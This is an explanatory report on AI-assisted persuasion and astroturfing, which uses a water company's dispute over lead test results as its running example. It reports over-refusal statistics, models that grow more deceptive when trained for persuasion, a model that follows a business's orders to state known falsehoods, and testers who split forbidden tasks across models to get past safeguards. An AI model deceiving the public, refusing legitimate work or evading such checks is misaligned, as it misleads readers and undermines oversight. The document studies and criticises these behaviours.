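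A warning could also make people distrust everything, including honest critics. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested this risk in July 2026 on about 750 American adults. Some received no briefing, some an accuracy prompt, and some a description of strategies used to spread misinformation. The paper concludes that knowing the strategies improved people's judgement without making them cynical. More people dropped out of the groups that read about the strategies (15%, against 8% in the others), but the researchers calculated that this could not have reversed the direction of their main results.

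These were lessons about general techniques, so they are weak support for a warning that tells parents to distrust "activists".

### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

Several experiments kept the content much the same and changed what people believed about its source. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, described the same kind of AI partner either as an AI or as an expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, made a similar comparison for conspiracy theories about COVID-19, but told some participants that the AI was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, changed the label on a written message about public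 policy. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct people's mistakes about economics after some of those people had read that it was biased against their political party.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | 955 people with a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject | "AI" or "expert" | Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between labels |
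| Ballot and colleagues | 554 Americans and Britons who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | "AI" or a named kind of human | Belief fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 6 points more with the human one |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 Americans | "AI", "human policy expert" or no label | Views moved by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between labels |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception | A strong warning of political bias or none | Agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 4 with the warning and by 1.20 without it |

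The result for written messages suggests that an organisation can disclose its use of an assistant without making its messages much less effective. The estimated difference between an AI label and no label was 0.1 points, and the data make a difference of more than about two points in either direction unlikely. However, older participants responded less well to a message labelled as AI than to one labelled as human.

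Earlier research seemed to show a larger penalty. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds after reading it, so Gallegos and colleagues measured support for the policy before and after people read the argument.

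The COVID-19 experiment is the best evidence that concealment can make a message more effective. It is also the closest to the water company's problem, because it deals with health. Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to help, but the false human label was nearly twice as effective. Participants considered the supposed human more neutral and less threatening to their freedom, and the difference in perceived neutrality seemed to explain part of the effect.

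The size of that difference is uncertain. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so those who remained in that group may have been the most trusting. They also had the AI write in a human-like tone under both labels, which may have seemed odd coming from a declared AI. The share of people who moved from belief to doubt was 18% with the human label and 12% with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boissin and colleagues found no advantage for a supposed expert, but their participants chose from a much wider range of subjects. People may care more about who is speaking when their health is at stake.

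The company could get some of this advantage honestly. One of its scientists could talk to parents, using evidence an assistant had gathered. She might still do worse than the invented journalist, because parents would know she worked for the company.

None of these experiments told people that a company had paid for the message. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings are the nearest equivalent, since they gave people a reason to think the speaker had an interest. The stronger version said that ChatGPT had been trained on data skewed towards the other party's sources, and showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This warning reduced the correction's effect by 28%. People who read it stayed in the conversation, wrote more and argued back more.

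A line such as "Paid for by the water company" is plainer and fairer than a hint about politics, so the loss it causes might be larger or smaller than 28%. Some loss seems likely, and it is hard to call that unfair, because readers should be somewhat sceptical when a company defends itself.

### Why the most persuasive reply is often less accurate

If the communications director asks the assistant for "the most persuasive reply possible", he may get more false statements, even though he has not asked it to lie.

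The evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared their views with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used another AI model to rate the accuracy of the 466,769 factual claims in the conversations, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

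Models were more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence than when told to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. The instruction to use facts and evidence moved views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than one point on average. Persuasion generally rose with the number of claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

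But the extra claims were less reliable. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training models to be more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move views by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Such a conversation contained about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while an average one contained between five and six, 16% of them inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives between six and seven false or doubtful claims per conversation instead of about one.

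The study does not establish why accuracy fell. One plausible explanation is that a model quickly uses up its strongest evidence and turns to weaker material when it has to keep producing facts. The inaccurate claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

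A wrong figure about lead could cause a parent to make a bad decision about her child. It would also give critics who found it a fair new complaint against a company that was right about the water. The director has no time to check 22 claims in each of several hundred conversations. He would do better to ask for the most persuasive reply that uses only the published test results, even though it will be shorter.

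Someone arguing against a conspiracy theory would probably lose little persuasive power by using only truthful arguments. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. With no instruction to be truthful, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. The smaller increase was partly due to conversations in which the model would not argue for the theory, but its arguments were also weaker when it did.

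Nearly all the theories were false, so a rule requiring truthfulness mostly hindered the side that was wrong. This should reassure the water company, which can refute the poisoning claim, but worry a client who wants to deny something true, such as the late publication of the results.

Truthful claims can still mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context. The water company could do the same by telling parents that every test met the legal standard and that anyone can read the results online. Both statements might be true, and a fact-checker who examined them one by one would miss the problem, but together they would suggest that nobody had grounds to complain about a delay.

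Organisations can expect the temptation to grow. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive than the experts. A small press office can now use AI this persuasive for very little money, whether or not the office has a good case.

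### What fake comments do to readers

Labelling experiments change who seems to have written one message. Astroturfing also changes how many people seem to agree with it.

Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed 2,353 people comments that imitated a Russian astroturfing campaign. They measured people's opinions and how certain they were, tested three kinds of advance warning, and found that the comments could persuade readers. In a related article, *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl report that a few such comments were enough to distort readers' idea of what the public thought. The topics included Syria and Russian interference in the 2016 American election.

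Most of the warnings gave little protection. The only one that worked refuted the arguments that later appeared in the comments, and its effect was short-lived. This gives little reason to expect an honest campaign to neutralise a fake one in advance.

The experiments tested the comments and the warnings against them, but no group saw the same arguments openly signed by the Russian government. We therefore can't tell how much of the persuasion came from the disguise and how much from the arguments. The water company could not use these results to predict what it would gain by replacing one signed statement with comments from fifty invented residents.

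Evidence from real platforms is rarer. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* compared users who interacted with suspected bots during Extinction Rebellion's environmental protests with similar users who interacted with humans. Contact with bots made posts by supporters and neutral users more negative in tone, but it had no such effect on opponents and did not make people less active. The study did not randomly assign contact with bots, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and bot-detection software makes mistakes. Still, the study suggests that fake accounts may make a discussion more negative without changing which side people are on, an effect that an opinion survey would miss.

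### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI-generated replies could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they posted the replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* counted more than a thousand comments.

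The AI invented identities for some of these accounts, including a male survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers read the comments before posting them to make sure none was harmful, but this could not fix the main problem, which was that the supposed authors did not exist. Someone who had been assaulted might have confided in a piece of software, believing it was a fellow survivor.

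The researchers eventually emailed the forum's moderators, who told its users on 26 April 2025. In the email, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to society to justify the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the project but gave the principal investigator a warning.

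Few others accepted the argument. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends researchers who study technology companies, also condemned it as unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. The most serious objection is that nobody had agreed to take part. Participants in Ballot and colleagues' study also believed a lie about who was speaking, but they had signed up for research that might involve deception. The researchers told them the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

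The moderators also denied that the deception was necessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using data from the same forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). An offline study cannot show how people respond to a new comment in a live argument, but researchers who need to know that can recruit volunteers, as all the survey experiments did.

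The case is poor evidence that undercover AI is highly persuasive, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The researchers decided not to publish their results, so other scientists cannot properly examine them. According to a repost of 404 Media's first article, Reddit's spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the account owners. Many comments may therefore have had few readers or none.

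The design would have been flawed even without the filters. People visit r/changemyview because they are willing to have their views challenged, so they may be unusually easy to persuade. The replies also combined arguments with invented life stories. If someone changed her mind after reading a reply from a supposed trauma counsellor, she might have been persuaded by the reasoning, the false profession or both. To measure what concealment added, the researchers would have needed to post comparable replies from accounts openly labelled as AI.

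### From a short survey to a long dispute

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, while a real campaign lasts months. The few that followed people for longer got different results on how quickly the effects fade. In a 2024 experiment, debunking a conspiracy theory had the same effect two months later, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. Political opinions may be harder to change permanently, because people soon hear the other side again.

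Survey participants also hear from one persuader at a time, whereas parents in the water dispute would read the company's reply, a neighbour's answer to it and several fake posts in the same evening. Some covert operators, including the business that ran over a hundred accounts with Claude's help, aim to become familiar members of a community before they try to persuade anyone. An experiment based on a single conversation can't measure how much that familiarity helps them persuade.

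Attention is another difference, because Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They caution that few people may choose to spend that long arguing about politics with an AI outside a survey. A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. A public page of test results should therefore affect each reader less than the best experimental results suggest, although it may reach far more people than a chatbot.

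Survey answers also don't always match what people do. In the last of the experiments that had AI argue for and against conspiracy theories, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theory had much less effect on what people would post, even when it changed what they believed. People may be more careful about what they say in public than what they privately suspect. If so, false campaigns may spread through ordinary users less easily than the changes in belief imply, though nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

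The largest gap is in subject matter. Any AI model can draw on a public record to answer a conspiracy theory about the moon landing, but much of the evidence about one town's water is in the company's files. The company is also a party to the dispute, unlike a model in a university study. Boman (2021) came closer to this situation in an online study of 965 people that examined how prebunking might protect an organisation's reputation from a disinformation attack. But reputation is a risky measure of success, because a company can also protect it by persuading customers to dismiss a true complaint.

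These studies also don't show what happens when customers discover months later that "Katie, mum of two" works in the press office. The one hint comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, who had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, then told participants that it had misled them and used a second AI to correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell to about six points below where it had started. Either the news of the deception or the new facts in the correction could explain the fall. The result still gives the company reason to doubt that customers Katie had persuaded would stay persuaded once they found out.

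## Tests of whether assistants keep to the line

ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi, but one refusal doesn't show how often an assistant would refuse similar requests, or how often it would turn away an honest press officer. To measure both, AI developers and outside researchers write large sets of requests, put them to a model and grade the answers.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude

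Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes several such tests. One consists of 600 single requests about elections. Half break Anthropic's usage policy, for example by asking for false information about voting, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Fable 5.1 declined all but one of the harmful requests (99.67%) and none of the legitimate ones.

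Another test uses whole conversations. Anthropic's policy experts describe an invented user's aims and tactics, and a second Claude model plays that user and tries to steer the conversation towards something harmful. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 90% of the election conversations.

Anthropic also introduced a set of conversations about influence operations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. The simulated users want things like a network of invented citizens or profiles of dissidents, and they reveal their purpose gradually. Many of their requests look like office work, such as fixing code, sorting posts or editing text. Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful result as a failure. This makes the test harder than the previous one, on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%, according to Anthropic's *An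 update on our election safeguards* (2026).

In one of the influence-operation tests, Fable 5.1 helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but declined to write a coordinated posting schedule or invent past activity for the accounts, which would have made them look like independent people. This was better than refusing everything, because the client might have been able to publish the messages under its own name.

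Anthropic's reviewers also found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In one conversation about an election, it kept refusing to produce a list of invented supporters but described in general terms how someone could make one. It was also more willing than other recent Claude models to follow a business's instructions to state something it knew was false, if it judged the harm to be low. For example, it might follow a water company's instruction to tell customers that late test results had come out on time.

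| Anthropic's test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful election requests declined | 99.67% | 100% |
| Legitimate election requests refused | 0% | 0.17% |
| Election conversations handled appropriately | 90% | 91% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 85.7% | 93.8% |

The differences on elections are within the margin of error. The last row covers 112 tasks in which the model controlled a computer, including some that involved surveillance, unauthorised data collection and the distribution of harmful content. Fable 5.1's lower score on these tasks matters for narrative monitoring, because tracking a narrative can easily turn into tracking particular critics.

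These scores are for the model without the monitoring and extra instructions that Anthropic adds in its products. With the Claude app's instructions, Fable 5.1 did better on harmful requests in general, but its score on the election conversations, 88%, was not clearly different.

Anthropic separately measures whether a model could run a covert campaign if it were willing to. The model has to run a campaign over several simulated weeks on simulated social media platforms with account bans and posting limits. In one scenario it tries to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions between social groups. At the hardest level, a version of Fable 5.1 with reduced safety training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

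The fully trained version refused both tasks, so it is held back by its training rather than by a lack of skill. A high score would be more worrying for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it to remove such refusals. But Claude also played the people the campaign was trying to influence, and Anthropic acknowledges that success with simulated people may not carry over to real ones.

### What OpenAI and Google measure

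OpenAI grades models on "safe completions", checking whether their answers and actions comply with its safety policies. A model can pass by helping with the safe part of a request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests based on difficult real conversations, including many that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones.

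OpenAI has published more about its election rules than about how often its models follow them. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated in October, restates the company's limits on campaigning but gives no refusal rates.

Google tests for a different danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of severe risk: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI that speeds up AI research. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the threshold for harmful manipulation applies to a model that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, leading to severe harm. A model well below that threshold could still write fifty convincing comments for invented residents.

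The three companies are therefore hard to rank. Their rules on campaigning also differ, so a refusal that OpenAI's policy requires could count as a mistake by Anthropic's standards.

### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers can put the same requests to every company's models. DisElect, which Williams and colleagues published in 2024, does this for election disinformation in Britain. It contains 2,200 malicious prompts asking for material for an influence operation and 50 harmless prompts about elections. Most of the 13 models tested broadly complied with the malicious prompts. The few that often refused them also refused harmless questions about elections, which suggests that the subject, rather than the deception, triggered the refusals.

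Those models are old, so the results don't show how current assistants behave. The design is still useful because a benchmark with only malicious prompts would have made the models that refused look better than they were.

In the 2025 Attempt to Persuade evaluation, one model is told to persuade someone of a claim, a second plays that person, and a third judges whether each message attempts to persuade. The evaluation measures willingness, so a clumsy argument for joining a terrorist group counts as much as a skilful one.

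Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test on newer models in February and found that leading assistants differed widely on the same requests. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, without any special technique to get around its safeguards. Google has since released newer models.

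Tests on extreme topics are a poor guide to how an assistant would treat a water company that truthfully says its water is safe. Arguing for that claim is fine, but an assistant that would never argue for terrorism might still write the argument in the voices of fifty invented people.

### What happens when a client rewards only results

A client can also make a model more deceptive without asking it to deceive anyone. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience and measured how the models' honesty changed. The title refers to an essay in which the god Moloch symbolizes competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value.

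El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions required them to stay true to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In one variant, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

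Each trained model then competed against its untrained self on new items, while GPT-4o checked the messages for deception. These are the results for text feedback, where winning 50% of contests would mean no improvement:

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% |
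| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% | -29% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, and also in five of six when El and Zou trained the models only on the winning messages. Populist language in the campaign statements also became more common. The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, are paired in its abstract but come from different training methods. The method that produced the 14.0% rise increased sales by 5.9 points.

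Some of the false claims were small. A pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing in Pakistan put the death toll at 80, when the article reported at least 78.

The most likely explanation is that readers saw the pitch but not the product description, so they could reward an attractive detail without knowing that the model had invented it. Training then made the model more likely to invent details again. The model was still instructed to be truthful, but no pitch lost a contest for breaking that instruction.

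A press office could produce the same effect without training a model. Suppose an assistant drafts two replies to each complaint about the water, and 2% of its drafts contain an invented detail. The office publishes both replies and gives the assistant the one with more likes as an example for the next round. If a draft with an invented detail gets more likes than one without 60% of the time, and each round's drafts resemble the examples, the share with invented details will reach about 11% after ten rounds. This can happen even though nobody in the office has asked for invented details, and each round looks like a slight improvement.

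The office could largely prevent this by checking drafts against the test results before publishing any. Likes would then affect only the choice between accurate replies.

The gains in persuasion seem real, since human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. But El and Zou did not show that the false claims were what persuaded people, and several of the increases in deception are tiny. Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose from about nine in 1,024 to 13. Its deceptive social media posts rose from 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

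The results also depended on the audience. The original simulated readers had short biographies, some based on film characters. When El and Zou replaced these with basic facts such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches still rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not rise.

Their measure of disinformation was also crude. It counted any number missing from the source, so it would catch an invented lead reading but not a history of the water tests that left out the late publication. The models were also far smaller than today's leading assistants. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar trade-off with real people. Training models to be more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

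Developers can block some of this training. OpenAI's safety checks rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election material, but did not block the same kind of training for sales or social media.

### Refusing honest clients

An assistant that refused everything would pass any test of harmful requests, but it would seriously fail a charity answering a false accusation or a resident writing to her councillor. Developers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses.

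Recent refusal rates are low. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on sensitive but acceptable requests in seven languages, and it refused none without extra instructions and 0.34% in the Claude app. For political writing, Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposite sides on the same issue. Fable 5.1 refused 2.1% of these prompts without extra instructions, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. Testing in pairs also shows whether a model helps one side more than the other. An assistant that wrote the water company's letter to the council but refused to write the parents' letter would be unfair even if it refused very few requests overall.

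A model that refuses none of 300 typical requests in a test could still have a true refusal rate as high as 1%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. More importantly, the legitimate requests in a benchmark may be easier to recognise than many that honest people make. A researcher who studies propaganda may ask for help sorting hundreds of fake posts. A press officer may want twenty angry comments from imaginary customers so that new staff can practise answering them. These requests closely resemble those in Anthropic's influence-operation test.

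All 16 scenarios in that test involve harmful uses, so a model that refused every user would get a perfect score. A fairer test would pair each dishonest user with one who asks for the same work for a legitimate reason. For example, one user could want the twenty angry comments for a training exercise and another to post under a rival's advertisement. The model would have to help the first and refuse the second.

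Graders can also mistake legitimate help for a violation. OpenAI investigated a low score for GPT-5.5 on hate speech and found that it came from requests to translate hateful material, which OpenAI's policies allow. A water company whose customers speak several languages might need such translations to understand abuse aimed at its staff.

An assistant can be needlessly suspicious even when it helps. OpenAI also checks whether its models add excessive or judgmental warnings. A charity that asks for a short reply to a false story should not have to delete a paragraph about the dangers of disinformation before using the reply.

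### One comment out of two hundred

Suppose someone asks an assistant to write, "We've drunk this water for years and never had a problem." A customer might want help describing her own experience, a novelist might need a line for a character, or the water company might want the first of two hundred statements to attribute to invented residents.

The sentence is the same in every case, so nobody can tell by reading it whether it came from the customer or the company. A filter strict enough to block the company's comment would block the customer's too. If the company asks for its two hundred comments one at a time, a test that grades each answer separately could mark all two hundred correct, even though together they form an astroturfing campaign.

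A conversation gives an assistant more information than a single request does, but Fable 5.1 scored almost ten points lower in the election conversations than on single requests. This is probably because a purpose that emerges slowly is hard to notice. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure that difficulty exactly. The simulated users eventually reveal what they want, which a real operator may never do.

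Operators can also divide the work between conversations or between assistants. Anthropic saw this in its cybersecurity tests, where outside testers split a forbidden task into parts that were each acceptable. A few succeeded, but only by using a second, weaker model to complete the work. Covert campaigns should be easier to divide this way, since each comment is useful by itself.

A developer can look for patterns across a customer's conversations. OpenAI's safety context safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations, and OpenAI has tested it on cases of self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. A similar system might flag an account that had requested two hundred fictional residents with different names, jobs and children. But the developer would also have to link and examine honest users' conversations, and a public relations agency that drafts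 statements for forty clients could look suspicious.

Tests could be more realistic if they gave a model a whole project instead of a single prompt. The model would get some, but not all, of the client's brief, drafts, list of accounts and publication plan, as often happens in practice. Graders would then check whether it completed the honest parts, declined to disguise the speaker, and asked whose names would appear on the comments if the brief didn't include them.

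## One organisation's requests, judged one by one

An assistant has to judge each task in the water company communications director's request separately. Suppose he sends it twelve more requests over the next month, ranging from routine office work to attempts to silence a critic. For each one, the assistant can help, help with a modified version, ask a question first, or refuse.

| Request | Verdict | Deciding question | Nearest acceptable version |
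|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise this week's criticism | Help | Can critics still speak? | As asked, without names |
| Separate false claims from true ones | Help | Is the content true and fair? | As asked, with a third group for unchecked claims |
| Draft a signed rebuttal with evidence | Help | Is the content true and fair? | As asked, admitting the late results |
| Write a prebunking page | Help with a change | Can critics still speak? | A warning about a false claim, not about the people making it |
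| Prepare staff to post under their own names, stating their employer | Help with a change | Is the support shown real? | A fact sheet, with no script or quota |
| Draft an article for a paid outside expert | Ask first | Is the speaker honestly identified? | An article the expert controls, with the payment stated |
| Write letters for residents to sign | Ask first | Is the support shown real? | One open letter that names the company as its author |
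| Create resident personas | Refuse | Is the support shown real? | Quotations from real customers who agree to them |
| Build "independent" sites to shape AI answers | Refuse | Is the speaker honestly identified? | A data page on the company's own site |
| Compile a file on the leading critic | Refuse | Can critics still speak? | A list of her complaints to the company, with answers |
| Report critics' posts in bulk | Refuse | Can critics still speak? | One documented report about the fake accounts |
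| Draft a legal threat over the true claim | Refuse | Can critics still speak? | A letter that admits the delay and apologises |

Giving reasons matters when drafting a message, though it doesn't decide any of these cases. A notice that said only "Trust us, your water is safe" might be honest, but it would give a worried parent nothing to check.

### Sorting what people say

The assistant can summarise the week's criticism without asking questions first, as long as it counts claims instead of tracking individuals. If the director asks for "hostile posts only", it should suggest a wider search. Otherwise the summary may leave out a customer who politely asks why the results were late, even though she most deserves an answer.

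The assistant needs the company's test records to separate false claims from true ones, and even then it won't be able to classify some of them. Suppose a mother writes that lead in her tap water made her son ill. Lead usually enters drinking water from pipes and fittings, often inside the home, so good readings elsewhere in town don't prove her wrong. The assistant should list her claim as unchecked and suggest testing her tap. If it treated her post as another copy of the poisoning rumour, the company might send a stock denial to a household that does have lead in its water.

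The assistant can't fully verify the records either. It may notice that a spreadsheet has no readings for one district, but it can't tell whether someone took the samples properly or threw out the bad ones. So its drafts should say what the company tested and found, rather than claim that everyone's water is safe. Anthropic prohibits false or misleading health information even when the speaker is honest about who they are.

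### A rebuttal that admits the delay

With the records in hand, the assistant could draft this notice for the company's website (the figures are invented):

> Some posts say that our water is poisoning children. In April we tested the tap water in 240 homes for lead. The highest reading was 3 micrograms per litre, and the legal limit is 10.
>
> We should have published these results by 15 May, but we published them on 26 June. People who complained about the delay were right, and we are sorry. [Reason for the delay: laboratory manager to supply.]
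>
> Our tests can't rule out a problem with the pipes in your own home. [Offer of a free test: director to confirm.] You can download every reading, with its date, from this page.
>
> [Name], Director of Communications

The brackets mark what only the company can supply. An assistant that filled the first one with "unexpected technical difficulties" would be inventing an excuse, and the company might publish it without noticing.

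The director may ask the assistant to remove the second paragraph. A real official, Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, made a similar request. He had used ChatGPT to write much of a local law on data centres, and a landowner then applied to rezone about 700 acres of forest for a technology park. According to *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026), Spell had not held a public hearing that state law required, and angry residents demanded answers. While drafting his replies, he told ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

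An assistant could properly help Spell with the tone of his email, or advise him to let the city's lawyer read it first. But it should ask whether the hearing took place, and it should not imply that the city followed the rules if it didn't. The useful reply to residents would have given a date for the missing hearing. The council later rescinded the data centre law (Downing, 2026, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*).

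The water company can leave out more than Spell could, because its notice is mainly about lead. It could publish the first and third paragraphs alone without saying anything false. The assistant can therefore cut the second paragraph, about the delay, after warning the director how the omission will look. It should not make the same cut in a page called "How we report our results", where leaving out the delay would mislead readers about the page's main subject. It should also refuse to add "We have always published our results on time."

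The director's instructions may also become public. A reporter obtained all 1,974 of Spell's ChatGPT sessions through a public records request, so residents can now read his instructions, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). A private company is less exposed to such requests, but a court could order it to hand over its records.

### Warnings and volunteers

The company should prebunk only claims it can already refute. Suppose the autumn tests are still under way and the director wants a page that says, "Ignore rumours about our autumn results." Nobody knows those results yet, so the company would be asking parents to dismiss a claim that may turn out to be true. The assistant can instead explain a trick already in use, such as the cropped laboratory report. The company should also admit the delay on the page.

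For the staff campaign, the assistant can write a one-page fact sheet with a request that employees say where they work and a note that taking part is optional. It should leave out ready-made posts, because busy employees would paste them unchanged. If the director then asks for a spreadsheet to record which employees have posted, the assistant should decline to build it, because participation isn't really voluntary when employees know their manager is keeping count.

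The fact sheet should also ask staff not to all reply to the same person. A parent who receives forty polite corrections from company employees in one evening may well stop posting. One reply from the official account gives her the same information without outnumbering her.

### Whose name will be on it?

The director next asks for a newspaper article about water safety "for Professor Martin". The assistant doesn't know whether the professor exists, has seen the data, or agrees with the company. It also doesn't know who is paying her or whether the newspaper knows about the payment. Whether it should help depends on the answers, so it should ask before drafting anything.

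If the company is paying her openly, the assistant can summarise the data and write a rough draft. She must be free to change the conclusions, including what the article says about the delay. The article should end with a line such as "The water company paid the author for this article and supplied the data." If the director wants that line removed, the assistant should stop, because readers would mistake a paid opinion for an independent one.

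Letters for residents to sign raise the same questions on a larger scale. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments against the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing advocacy letters. According to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation reprinted by Government Technology, the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. The board rejected the plan seven to five.

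Five replies can't show how many of the comments were false. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15% and 95%. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for it, said it had educated people about the costs and made it easy for them to write to the board. That would be a legitimate service if the senders had approved their letters. He did not answer questions about who paid. In March 2026, lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), a press release from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the fees. One of them, Senator Ben Allen, said, "Californians deserve to know who was behind it".

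The water company's assistant should therefore find out whether each resident will read and approve her letter before anyone sends it, and whether the letter will say who wrote it. A request for two hundred different wordings should make the assistant more cautious, because varied wording hides the fact that somebody organised the letters, which a councillor would see at once if they were identical.

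An honest way to get varied letters is to ask each resident what she wants to tell the council and help her say it. Some will want to complain about the late results. If the company won't pass those letters on, it should at least tell the council that it is sending only the supportive ones.

Four questions cover most of these cases:

- Who will publish this, and under what name?
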